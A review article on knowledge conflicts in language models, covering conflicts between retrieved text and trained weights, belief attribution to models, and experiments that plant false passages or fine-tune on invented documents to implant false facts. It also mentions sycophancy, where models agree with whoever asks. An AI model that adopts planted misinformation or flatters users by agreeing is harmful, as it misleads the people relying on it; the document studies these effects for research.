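# Context-memory, inter-context and intra-memory knowledge conflicts in language models

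## The three kinds of knowledge conflict

A large language model answers a question by continuing text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the text in its input together determine those probabilities. A knowledge conflict is a factual disagreement between the weights and the input, or within either one. A news article in the input may contradict the answer the weights would produce, or two articles in the input may contradict each other. The weights alone may also produce different answers to the same question when it is reworded.

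Research on knowledge conflicts grew out of open-domain question answering, where a system uses a document collection to answer questions on any subject. Longpre and colleagues drew attention to these conflicts in 2021 by swapping names in passages so that the passages contradicted what a model had learned. The problem has become more pressing since, because many systems now draw on both retrieved documents and the model's trained weights for every question.

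### Facts in the weights and facts in the text

Language models learn facts as a by-product of training, which adjusts their weights so that they predict the training text better. For example, a trained model will complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) traces the study of this effect to 2019, when researchers first proposed that BERT, an early language model, could hold relations between things in its weights. By 2022, other researchers had found ways to locate and edit such facts.

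On the usual account, a model recalls a fact about a person in stages. Early layers gather the name onto its last token, later layers add facts about the person to that token, and the model then extracts the requested fact at the end of the prompt. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, the source of the Merkel example, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that would still give the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, often with unneeded layers in between, and most could also be retrieved through a second, deeper set of layers. A stored fact is therefore not a single entry, and a contradiction in a model's memory need not look like two entries side by side.

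Parametric memory, or parametric knowledge, is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. It stops growing when training ends. Context is all the text in the model's input when it answers: instructions, the user's words, earlier turns of the conversation, and any passages added by other software. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and adds them to the context before the model answers, without changing the weights. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) classifies RAG as a use of non-parametric memory, which is information stored outside the model until a program adds it to the prompt.

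A model's answer is closed-book if the model has no passages in its context, and open-book if it has them. Closed-book answers are the standard way to find out what parametric memory contains. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this setting "parametric-only".

RAG rests on the assumption that retrieved text is more reliable than the model's weights, which is often but not always true. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives the example of a search engine that in May 2024 told people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, but one page was a joke in a forum thread and the other was a satirical article.

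### The classification and its notation

The standard classification comes from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024). *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) restates it unchanged. The survey illustrates the classification with the question of which team has won the most FIFA World Cup championships.

Here, *q* is the question, *c* is a passage, and *a*(*c*) is the answer that the passage supports. The model's closed-book answer is *f*(*q*), and its answer with the passage in the context is *f*(*q*, *c*). A rewording of *q* that keeps its meaning is *q*′.

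| Kind | Test | In the World Cup example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-memory conflict | *a*(*c*) is incompatible with *f*(*q*) | A retrieved document has Germany as the most successful team; the closed-book answer is Brazil |
| Inter-context conflict | *a*(*c*₁) is incompatible with *a*(*c*₂) | One document has Germany, another Brazil, and the user thinks it is Argentina |
| Intra-memory conflict | *f*(*q*) is incompatible with *f*(*q*′) | With nothing to read, the model produces Brazil in one answer and Italy in another |

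The test for a context-memory conflict follows *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025), which splits each prompt into a context and a query and defines parametric knowledge as the model's response to the query alone. Bae and colleagues caution that calling knowledge parametric or contextual does not imply that it is correct. In the survey's example, the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. In an example from *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), the document is right and the model's answer is outdated. Asked who runs Amazon Web Services, the model answers Andy Jassy from memory, while the passage gives Matt Garman, who took the post in June 2024.

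The table gives the condition for a conflict. To see how the model resolves it, one compares the closed-book answer *f*(*q*) with *f*(*q*, *c*), the answer the model gives when shown the passage. If the two match, the model has kept its closed-book answer despite the contradicting passage, which is called retention. If *f*(*q*, *c*) matches the passage's answer *a*(*c*), the model has followed the context. The model can also give a third answer or none. The context-following rate is the share of conflict items on which the model follows the context.

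Not all published figures use this denominator. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a memorization ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. Suppose a model meets 100 contradicting passages, follows 40, keeps its own answer on 40 and gives some other answer on 20. Its context-following rate and retention rate are both 40%, but its memorization ratio is 50% because that ratio excludes the 20 other answers. Two papers can therefore appear to disagree about a model only because they use different denominators.

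A person can identify an inter-context conflict by reading the documents, without running any model. A context-memory conflict, however, exists only relative to a particular model, because the same passage may contradict one model's memory, agree with another's, and concern a subject on which a third has no stored answer. Xu and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to select, for each model they test, the items on which that model's memory contradicts the passage. Otherwise, the results mix cases in which the model replaces its stored answer with the passage's and cases in which it had no stored answer to replace.

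The term "closed-book" is also slightly inaccurate, because the prompt nearly always includes an instruction. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, write their inputs as [*P*; *q*] and [*P*; *q*, *c*], where *P* is a fixed instruction that describes the task. The instruction does not harm the comparison as long as it is the same in both inputs, but a different instruction may produce a different closed-book answer.

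An older division has only two kinds of conflict. Su and colleagues, writing a few months after the survey's first version, attribute this division to existing work. Conflicts in retrieved knowledge arise when fetched information contradicts parametric memory, and conflicts in embedded knowledge arise in training from discrepancies in the training text. Feng and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2023 between external and internal conflicts. The problem with the retrieved category is that it combines situations the survey separates. Under that heading, Su and colleagues test both a single passage that contradicts the model's memory and a pair of passages that contradict each other. A model's response to the single passage shows how much it relies on the text over its parametric memory. Its response to the pair also depends on which passage comes last, how each is written, and how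 well each fits the question.

### What causes each kind

Xu and colleagues name two causes of context-memory conflict. One is outdated memory, which they call temporal misalignment, where the world has changed since the model's training ended. The other is misinformation, which can reach the model through retrieved documents or the conversation itself. The model should follow the passage if its memory is outdated, but not if the passage is misinformation. Comparing *f*(*q*) with *a*(*c*) gives the same result in both cases, and Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing remedies to the failure to distinguish them.

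Measuring how strongly a passage conflicts with the model's own answer does not show which of them is wrong either. AdaCAD, a method for steering a model's output, gives the passage more weight the more it shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In the tests in *Don't Pick a Winner*, this shift was the same size whether the model's own answer was right or wrong.

Inter-context conflict has similar causes in the retrieved documents. A search can return false pages along with true ones, or an old page along with its update. Both causes are independent of the model that reads the pages.

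The survey gives three causes of intra-memory conflict. During training, the model may take in contradictory statements, or learn loose associations between words that often occur together, so that its answer depends on which words a question contains. When the model answers, random sampling may pick different tokens on different runs. After training, someone may have changed a small part of the model's weights to replace one fact. If the edit does not carry over to other wordings, the model gives the new answer to some questions and the old one to others.

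Developers use RAG and knowledge editing to deal with outdated memory, but both can also cause knowledge conflicts. RAG leaves the old fact in the weights, so a conflict with the new document is unavoidable, as Xu and colleagues point out. An edit that generalises badly replaces an outdated memory with an inconsistent one.

### Differing answers and contradictory training data

The survey defines intra-memory conflict as a model giving different responses to similar inputs, and names training data as the main cause. Later authors have tended to include the cause in the definition. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) describes intra-memory conflict in one place as inconsistent information encoded in the model's parametric knowledge, and in another as different responses to similar inputs, due primarily to conflicting training data. Su and colleagues define their embedded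 conflicts by the training text alone. These definitions place the conflict in the data, the weights or the answers, and a conflict in one does not always come with a conflict in the others.

A model can answer rewordings of the same question differently even when contradictory training data are an unlikely explanation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put reworded questions to 13 models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B, with random sampling switched off. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of rewordings received conflicting results. The instability extended to mathematics. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% in the original wording and 89.7% on average across the rewordings. Its training text is unlikely to have contained conflicting answers to these problems. The wording more probably changed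 how the model did the calculation.

The 47% figure has two limitations, though neither comes close to explaining the effect away. On the factual questions, the comparison is between grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted), so two different wrong answers count as agreement, and an answer and a refusal count as disagreement. Also, human checkers agreed that a rewording asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, so a few rewordings may have changed the question, and one flawed rewording is enough to make a whole set look inconsistent.

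A model may also give differing answers because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Marjanović and colleagues note that missing information and competing information both spread a model's probabilities over many answers. A model that has never learned a minor footballer's birthplace will guess, and its guess will change from one attempt to the next. The behavioural test counts this as an intra-memory conflict, even though the model has no conflicting facts in memory. *KScope* (2025) separates the two cases by making absent knowledge one of its five knowledge statuses.

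Contradictory training data can also leave a model with a clear preference. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of invented people, one version written like a newspaper and the other like a novel. The trained model gave the newspaper version the higher probability on 63.9% of the test statements. They also found that models favor the kind of source that most of the other data support. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, but 48.8%, which amounts to no preference, when the errors followed a single consistent false rule.

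A preference of this kind may not show in a model's answers. With sampling switched off, a model that assigns one answer a somewhat higher probability than its rival can produce that answer every time, so nobody questioning it would learn that its training text contained both. Even Li and colleagues' 63.9% describes a whole set of statements and does not mean that the model's answers vary on any one of them.

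The behavioural definition of intra-memory conflict is the more practical one, because anybody can test it, while almost nobody can search a commercial model's training data. But meeting this definition establishes less than the name "intra-memory conflict" suggests. Differing answers show that parametric memory does not determine a single answer under the test conditions, but they don't show why. For example, at a high enough sampling temperature, any model will sometimes give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right, so a report of inconsistency means little without the sampling settings.

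### Memory that sits in the context

Context is the text in the input, and memory is what the model has stored in its weights. The two are easy to confuse because things called "memory" are often supplied as input text, which makes them context.

A model's own earlier answer is one of them. Suppose a model answers a question from parametric memory and the user then asks a related one. The first answer came out of the weights, but by now it is text in the input, and it acts on the model as text. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained a yes/no question ("Is chess a sport?"), a reply in the model's own turn that the experimenter had fixed as Yes or No, and a second question about the same thing. Armstrong then compared the log-odds of Yes on the second question:

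κ = ℓ(*q*₂ | *a*₁ = Yes) − ℓ(*q*₂ | *a*₁ = No)

Here ℓ is the log odds of Yes against No, and a positive κ means that the first answer shifts the second towards agreement. The two conversations use the same weights and differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. In all 22 models, the first answer shifted the second, though not always towards agreement.

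Testing for intra-memory conflict therefore requires a fresh conversation for each rewording of the question. If *q*′ follows *q* in the same conversation, the first answer acts as context *c*, so the second answer is *f*(*q*′, *c*) rather than *f*(*q*′). The model may then look more or less consistent than its memory is.

The survey does not separate these categories strictly. Under context-memory conflict, it lists an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models had to combine retrieved text with a passage they had generated from memory. The generated passage came from the model's memory, but it was supplied as context alongside the retrieved text, so the conflict was also between two passages. The models preferred the generated passage, and the survey attributes this partly to a property of the text, its closer resemblance to the question.

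Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, raise the same difficulty. Many of them keep notes on past sessions in a store that developers call "memory". *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) describes an agent that has to deploy an application. A saved note gives the user's deployment address as api.legacy.com, while a procedure file from the developer requires api.v2.com. Pandey correctly classes this clash as inter-context, because software injects both into the context before the model acts, and the model's training has no bearing on which address this user had. Pandey's collection also includes clashes over the format of a reply, the steps of a procedure, and permissions. Calling these knowledge conflicts stretches the term, because they concern what the agent should do rather than what is true.

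*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory stored in discrete units that one can see and edit from memory stored in parameters. It counts small add-on sets of weights as parametric even though developers can attach and detach them. This distinction suggests a rough test, which is to delete the text and ask the model the same question again. If the model can no longer supply the information, it was contextual.

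### Two conflicts at once

A model given two passages that disagree usually also has a closed-book answer. If *f*(*q*) matches *a*(*c*₁) and contradicts *a*(*c*₂), the passages have an inter-context conflict with each other, and the second passage also has a context-memory conflict with the weights. When the model then chooses the first passage, it may do so because of the passages' merits or because the first one agrees with its memory.

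In 2024, Su and colleagues tested both arrangements on 12 models from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 families. Every model had a memorization ratio below 50% when given only a contradicting passage. Adding a passage that agreed with the model's memory raised the ratios above 50%, and they interpreted this as confirmation bias. The size of the increase overstates the bias, because a model that chose between the two passages at random would score 50%. Only the excess over 50% can be attributed to memory, and even that needs a control, such as giving the same two passages to a model with a different closed-book answer.

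The notation also treats *f*(*q*) as a single answer, but a model with intra-memory conflict may produce one answer in 60% of samples and another in 40%. If a passage supports the 40% answer, it is unclear whether the passage contradicts the model's memory. An experimenter who draws one sample will record a conflict or an agreement depending on luck. When the survey appeared, it described the interplay of intra-memory conflict with the other kinds as unexplored. Marjanović and colleagues studied it the same year with Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B. Contrary to what one might expect, they found that passages had the most effect on answers about facts that rarely or never change, and less on answers about facts for which they expected memory to be divided.

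### Disagreements that are only apparent

All three tests depend on the word "incompatible", and two different answers can be compatible. Liu and Roth use the example of a question about George Washington's occupation. One source describes the first president of the United States, and another describes a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Both sources are right because the question could refer to either man. In their other example, the question is which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first, and the correct answer depends on the country.

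Adding dates can also resolve an apparent conflict, but only for some questions. "Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services" and "Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services" are compatible once each has its year attached. But the question of who runs the company *now* calls for one name, so the two answers conflict. Whether a conflict is real therefore depends on *q* as well as on the sources, and *q* has to specify the person, the place and the date before the answers can be meaningfully compared.

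Some constructed datasets label claims as conflicting even when they don't contradict what a model has learned. Su and colleagues create temporal conflicts by attaching a future date to a false claim, as in "Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035". For semantic conflicts, they attribute the false fact to a different person with the same name. Neither claim contradicts what a model has learned about the present-day Musk. If the question then asks about Musk without specifying a date or which Musk, a model that keeps its closed-book answer may have interpreted the passage correctly, so it would be a mistake to score that answer as ignoring the passage.

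Researchers disagree more about whether a difference in level of detail is a conflict than they do about dates or namesakes. Most readers would see no conflict if one source said a person was born in France and another said Paris. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) likewise counts two sentences as conflicting only if they concern the same specific fact and cannot both be true; a difference in specificity is not enough. The classification of search results by Cattan and colleagues, which *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) adopts, also treats sources that differ only in granularity as agreeing. Yet granularity is one of the six types of passage conflict in the dataset of Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. The same pair of passages could therefore count as a conflict in one collection and as agreement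 in another, and part of the difference between published conflict rates comes from this choice rather than from the documents or the models.

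## What would count as a model's belief

Two answers can be incompatible without the model believing either of them. A model that tells one user that the Earth orbits the Sun will assert the opposite when another user asks it to play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 characters from the past. The model took on the character's identity in every answer they checked, but the internal activity that separates true statements from false ones changed little.

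A correct closed-book answer in the model's ordinary voice shows that the weights carry some information, but this too is not enough to show a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

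In the study of knowledge conflicts, a model's belief can be defined as an answer that the model gives consistently across wordings and samples, prefers to rival answers, and uses in other tasks. The first condition rules out guesses, the second rules out agreement with whatever the user suggests, and the third rules out phrases the model can only recite. A stable answer should still be open to revision. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed an early set of tests that required sensitivity to new information as well as some logical consistency. A model that changes its answer after reading a good document may therefore be revising a belief appropriately.

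### Four conditions on an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief inside the model instead of in its answers, because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they pick happens. A model cannot receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

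They look instead for a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark in working out what to write. Researchers usually search for one with a probe, a small separate program that tries to read the mark from the model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what the probe finds belief-like, all of which come in degrees:

- **Accuracy.** On well-settled subjects, where the model ought to have true beliefs, most of what the probe reads off should be true. Otherwise the supposed beliefs could not help to explain why the model performs well.
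- **Coherence.** The reading should be the same for a sentence and its rewording, opposite for a sentence and its negation, and available for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. If an experimenter pushes the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

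No condition is enough on its own. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that others had trained for accuracy. It scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences with "not" in them. The probe had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent a property as "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein also report weak evidence against uniformity, since the internal direction that marks truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities.

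The accuracy condition applies to a whole body of settled facts, so a model can meet it and still have a false belief about any one of them, such as that Andy Jassy still runs Amazon Web Services. In a context-memory conflict, the outdated answer may therefore be as much a belief as a correct one.

### The case against attributing beliefs

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known argument against attributing beliefs to language models. Asked which country lies south of Rwanda, a model answers "Burundi". According to Shanahan, the model has only predicted that "Burundi" is likely to follow those words, which is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model also predicts that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. He also argues that belief requires the ability to update on evidence from the world, and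 a model on its own cannot check its words against the world.

Shanahan considers retrieval as a possible answer to that last point, using the example of a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and corrects its model accordingly. The candidate for belief is then the whole system, while the model inside it is still a sequence predictor. Shanahan is cautious about attributing belief even to the system, because it does not share a world with other language users as people do. If we attribute belief to the whole system anyway, a context-memory conflict becomes a disagreement between two of its parts, and it may be a mistake to ask which part "really" believes its answer.

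Some readers took this for a claim that models are nothing but next-token predictors. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his concern is with how people use words, not with metaphysics. The 2022 paper had already allowed that some system built on a language model could one day be properly described as having beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from sequence prediction confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. The reply succeeds against the claim that models *cannot* have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any model has them, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open.

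Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection that this reply does not answer. They grant that a model may represent the world, but ask what makes a representation a belief. Belief has truth as its standard of correctness, so falsely believing that you are head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake, while imagining it is not. The internal states of a model fresh from pre-training (the stage at which it only learns to predict text) have a different standard, fit to the training data. A false picture of the world would be correct by that standard if it predicted the data better.

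On this argument, a model can acquire beliefs after pre-training, for instance when developers fine-tune it on human ratings that reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true, which may be false. The argument also implies that intra-memory conflict is a fault only in a model that is supposed to be truthful, which includes the chatbots that most people use. Training text contradicts itself, so a purely pre-trained model that gives incompatible answers may be reproducing its data faithfully.

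Other researchers set aside what belief is and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior. For Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behavior by treating it as having one. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. They then used some of the responses to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief in that case, and used that number to predict the remaining responses.

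For highly capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked responses correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They did much worse for weak models. Smolin and Wilder say that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. Their subject matter also differs from that of research on knowledge conflicts, because their models judged cases from evidence in the prompt and did not recall stored facts. But the link with capability is a concern for the older research on knowledge conflicts, since much of it tested models of around 7 billion parameters, and attributing beliefs to them may predict little.

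### A filter that experimenters can run

Few experimenters can apply four philosophical conditions to thousands of facts. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a filter that needs only the model's answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze start with questions for which real documents support two incompatible answers, such as whether most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing or in fields like IT and medicine. With sampling switched off, they show the model each answer separately and ask, in several yes-or-no wordings, whether it is correct. A fact counts as part of the model's belief only if the model accepts one answer under every wording and rejects the other.

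The rejection requirement guards against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person asking. A model that says yes to everything would accept both answers and fail. Sun and colleagues caution that the filter "mitigates, but does not fully eliminate, sycophancy", and treat the surviving facts as a conservative lower bound on what the model believes. That is reasonable for the total, since the filter excludes a real belief whenever the model also agrees to the rival answer. It is less safe to infer a belief from a single surviving fact, because a slight tendency to agree could lead a model with no view to accept one answer and reject the other.

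Of about 13,700 questions, the filter kept 6,217 for Qwen2.5 7B, 177 for OLMo2 7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2, the newest model tested. The two 7B models are unlikely to differ 35-fold in knowledge, so how they tend to answer yes/no questions probably accounts for much of the gap.

The filter tests part of coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. It does not test accuracy, which would be hard to do where good sources disagree. It also does not test use, and the models did not consistently use the answers that passed. Sun and colleagues later put the surviving questions in multiple-choice form, told the models to answer from their own belief, and supplied a passage that *agreed* with it. GPT-5.2 chose the supposedly believed answer 89% of the time and Mistral 7B only 63%. Passing the filter is therefore good evidence of a stable yes/no response, but weaker evidence of a belief in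 the working sense.

### Following a passage is not adopting its claim

Experiments on context-memory conflict often use a planted passage, which experimenters write or alter to support a chosen wrong answer. If the model gives that answer, the passage may have changed its belief, or the model may only be following the prompt, which usually tells it to answer from the passage.

To test whether a model believes a claim it has read in a passage, researchers can keep the passage in context and tell the model to use its own knowledge, challenge the claim, or set a task in which the claim matters. Deleting the passage and asking again doesn't test this, because reading doesn't change the weights and the model will therefore return to its closed-book answer.

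Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did all of these with Llama 3.3 70B. They put false facts in the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), choosing the most effective of 20 drafts for each. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one of the tasks was to write code for a smart oven. The model consistently used the false facts, except the most blatant ones. Then they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Its support for the false facts fell substantially, and it often conceded in a debate with a second model.

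Slocum and colleagues gave the same instruction, which announced a falsehood, to versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents about a false fact. Those versions mostly maintained the claim. The prompted model's retreat therefore reflects how shallowly it held the claim, not just the announcement. Use in other tasks is too weak a test by itself, since the prompted model passed it.

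Sometimes a prompt does seem to change a belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and it almost always dropped less plausible roles when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

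Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular context. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in probability estimates for the same case depended on which reasoning text the instance had already produced. An instance that has read a passage may therefore hold a belief that the model in general does not. We cannot tell from the context-following rate alone whether the instance believes the passage or follows it without believing it.

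Instructing a model to answer from its own knowledge can also miss a belief it still holds. Sun and colleagues used this instruction, and their models often still gave the passage's answer on facts that had passed the filter. A model that repeats its closed-book answer has kept it despite the passage, but one that doesn't may only have failed to ignore the passage.

### Choosing a passage is not believing it

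When two passages in the context disagree, a model may answer from one because that passage came last or because its answer appeared more often, rather than because the model judged it more credible. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage could increase reliance on it as much as adding an explanation did. A copy adds no evidence, so a preference that grows with copying is not a judgment of credibility. However, a model that gives weight to agreement among independent sources may be reasoning well.

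An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving each answer the same number of passages, of similar length, and swapping their order. If the model's choice follows the position, order explains it. If the model keeps choosing the same passage, something in that passage explains the choice, though this could still be its style or its closeness to the question. Repeating the test with an invented subject removes the influence of parametric memory.

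Even a choice that holds up under all these checks may show only which option the model picks as fitting the question. A test of belief would use a different task. For example, if two passages give different closing times for a museum, the experimenter can ask the model for a day's itinerary, see which closing time the plan follows, and then challenge that choice.

### Two answers are not two beliefs

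When a model answers "Brazil" to one wording of a question and "Italy" to another, perhaps it more often believes neither answer than both, and the difference comes from ignorance or random sampling.

Sampling is the easier of these to check. The experimenter repeats the same wording many times and compares the variation in answers with the variation between wordings. If the two are equal, the rewording had no effect. Ignorance tends to produce many scattered answers rather than two recurring ones. Semantic entropy quantifies this scatter by measuring how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings.

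A further test uses the definition of credence, or strength of belief, that Hofweber and colleagues propose. For a claim *p*, one asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and computes

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

where as(*p*) is the total probability of all the ways of assenting and ds(*p*) that of all the ways of dissenting. Refusals and evasions drop out. A credence of 0.6 in Brazil and 0.4 in Italy is a single state of doubt, which will produce both answers under sampling. Two contradictory beliefs would show as high credence in both. So would sycophancy, and the test therefore needs a third answer that no source supports, such as Iceland. If the model assents to Iceland too, it is just agreeing.

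A model can also give differing responses when it uses the same belief for different purposes. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed as a probability threshold. Such a model could call an event likely and refuse a favorable bet on it without having changed its estimate. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

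### One rate, two facts

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter asks a model for the year the *Titanic* sank and the birthplace of an obscure footballer. The planted passages give 1915 and Preston. Each cell describes 100 answers, ten for each of ten wordings of the question.

| Condition | *Titanic* | Footballer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 1912: 97; other years: 3 | Leeds: 14; Preston: 1; other towns: 85 |
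| Passage, with the instruction to answer from it | 1915: 98; 1912: 2 | Preston: 98; other towns: 2 |
| Same passage, with the instruction to ignore it and use own knowledge | 1912: 91; 1915: 7; other years: 2 | Leeds: 12; Preston: 40; other towns: 48 |

The context-following rate is 98% for both. For the *Titanic*, the model set aside a stable answer because it was instructed to, and it gave 1912 again as soon as the instruction changed. Nothing suggests that it ever believed 1915. It had no stable answer for the footballer. Leeds comes up 12 times in the last row, but it came up 14 times with no passage, so the model is still guessing rather than returning to a stable answer.

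The footballer should arguably not count as a conflict item, but an experimenter who sampled only one closed-book answer would record a conflict whenever that answer was a town other than Preston, which would happen 99 times out of 100.

The 40 answers of "Preston" in the last row are harder to interpret. The passage still influenced the model after the instruction to ignore it. The instance may have adopted the claim, or it may only have been guessing and picked the one town it had just read. Challenging the answer, or setting a task that depends on the birthplace without asking for it, would help distinguish these explanations.

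## Experiments that plant one false passage

The most common way to study context-memory conflict is to create one with a single planted passage. The standard design has four steps:

1. Ask the question with no passage in the context and record the closed-book answer. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model might answer "Germany".
2. Choose a rival answer of the same kind, such as another country, and make a passage that supports it.
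3. Ask the question again with the passage in the context, usually with an instruction to use it.
4. Count how often the model follows the passage, keeps its closed-book answer or gives some other answer.

The experimenter has choices to make at each step, and some of them can change the result by tens of percentage points. This is one reason two well-known studies with this design seemed to contradict each other.

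### Swapping a name in a real passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) started from real passages that contained the answer to a question. A program replaced every mention of the answer with another name, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The researchers fine-tuned T5, a Google language model from 2019, to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then tested it. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, and another on NewsQA, which contains questions about news articles.

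The original figures are more mixed than later papers suggest when they cite the result as proof that models stick to what they have learned, as they often do. The NewsQA model gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, but the Natural Questions model did so at most 20% of the time. The Natural Questions model also rarely gave the substituted answer more than 50% of the time, so roughly 30% or more of its answers were neither. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers and found that almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. In one case, the program had edited a passage to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

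The editing itself, rather than the contradiction, caused some of this confusion. In one control, the program replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The model still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

Retention was also concentrated on questions and answers seen in fine-tuning. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions it had trained on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Much of the apparent reliance on world knowledge was therefore memory of the fine-tuning set.

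Fine-tuning also affected how much the model relied on a passage. The training used whatever the search step ranked first, which did not always contain the answer. The worse the search step in training, the more often the model ignored the passage when tested. When Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, enlarging it by about a quarter, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

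In their version of step 1, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, and did not ask for a closed-book answer. A model that took "Germany" from the passage may have had no answer of its own to retain. Including such questions lowers the retention rate, so the figures may understate how often a model with a stored answer kept it.

### Having a model write the passage

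Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, took more care over the closed-book answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions without a passage, had each model write out the background to its answer, and dropped the questions it could not answer. They kept wrong answers, since these also come from the model's weights. They then showed each model its own background text and asked again, removing the questions where its answer changed. On PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, this happened 4.7% of the time for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Of about 14,300 questions, some 7,900 remained for ChatGPT and 9,500 for GPT-4.

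For each remaining example, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a conflicting answer, and a second program checked that the passage supported that answer. One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions the royal palace there and the French government's official website. The models then had to choose between their own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

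The models mostly chose the passage's answer. Xie and colleagues manually examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its own answer, and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, questions that common sense settles, or leading questions. When the researchers added a second passage that agreed with the model's memory, the models kept their own answers far more often.

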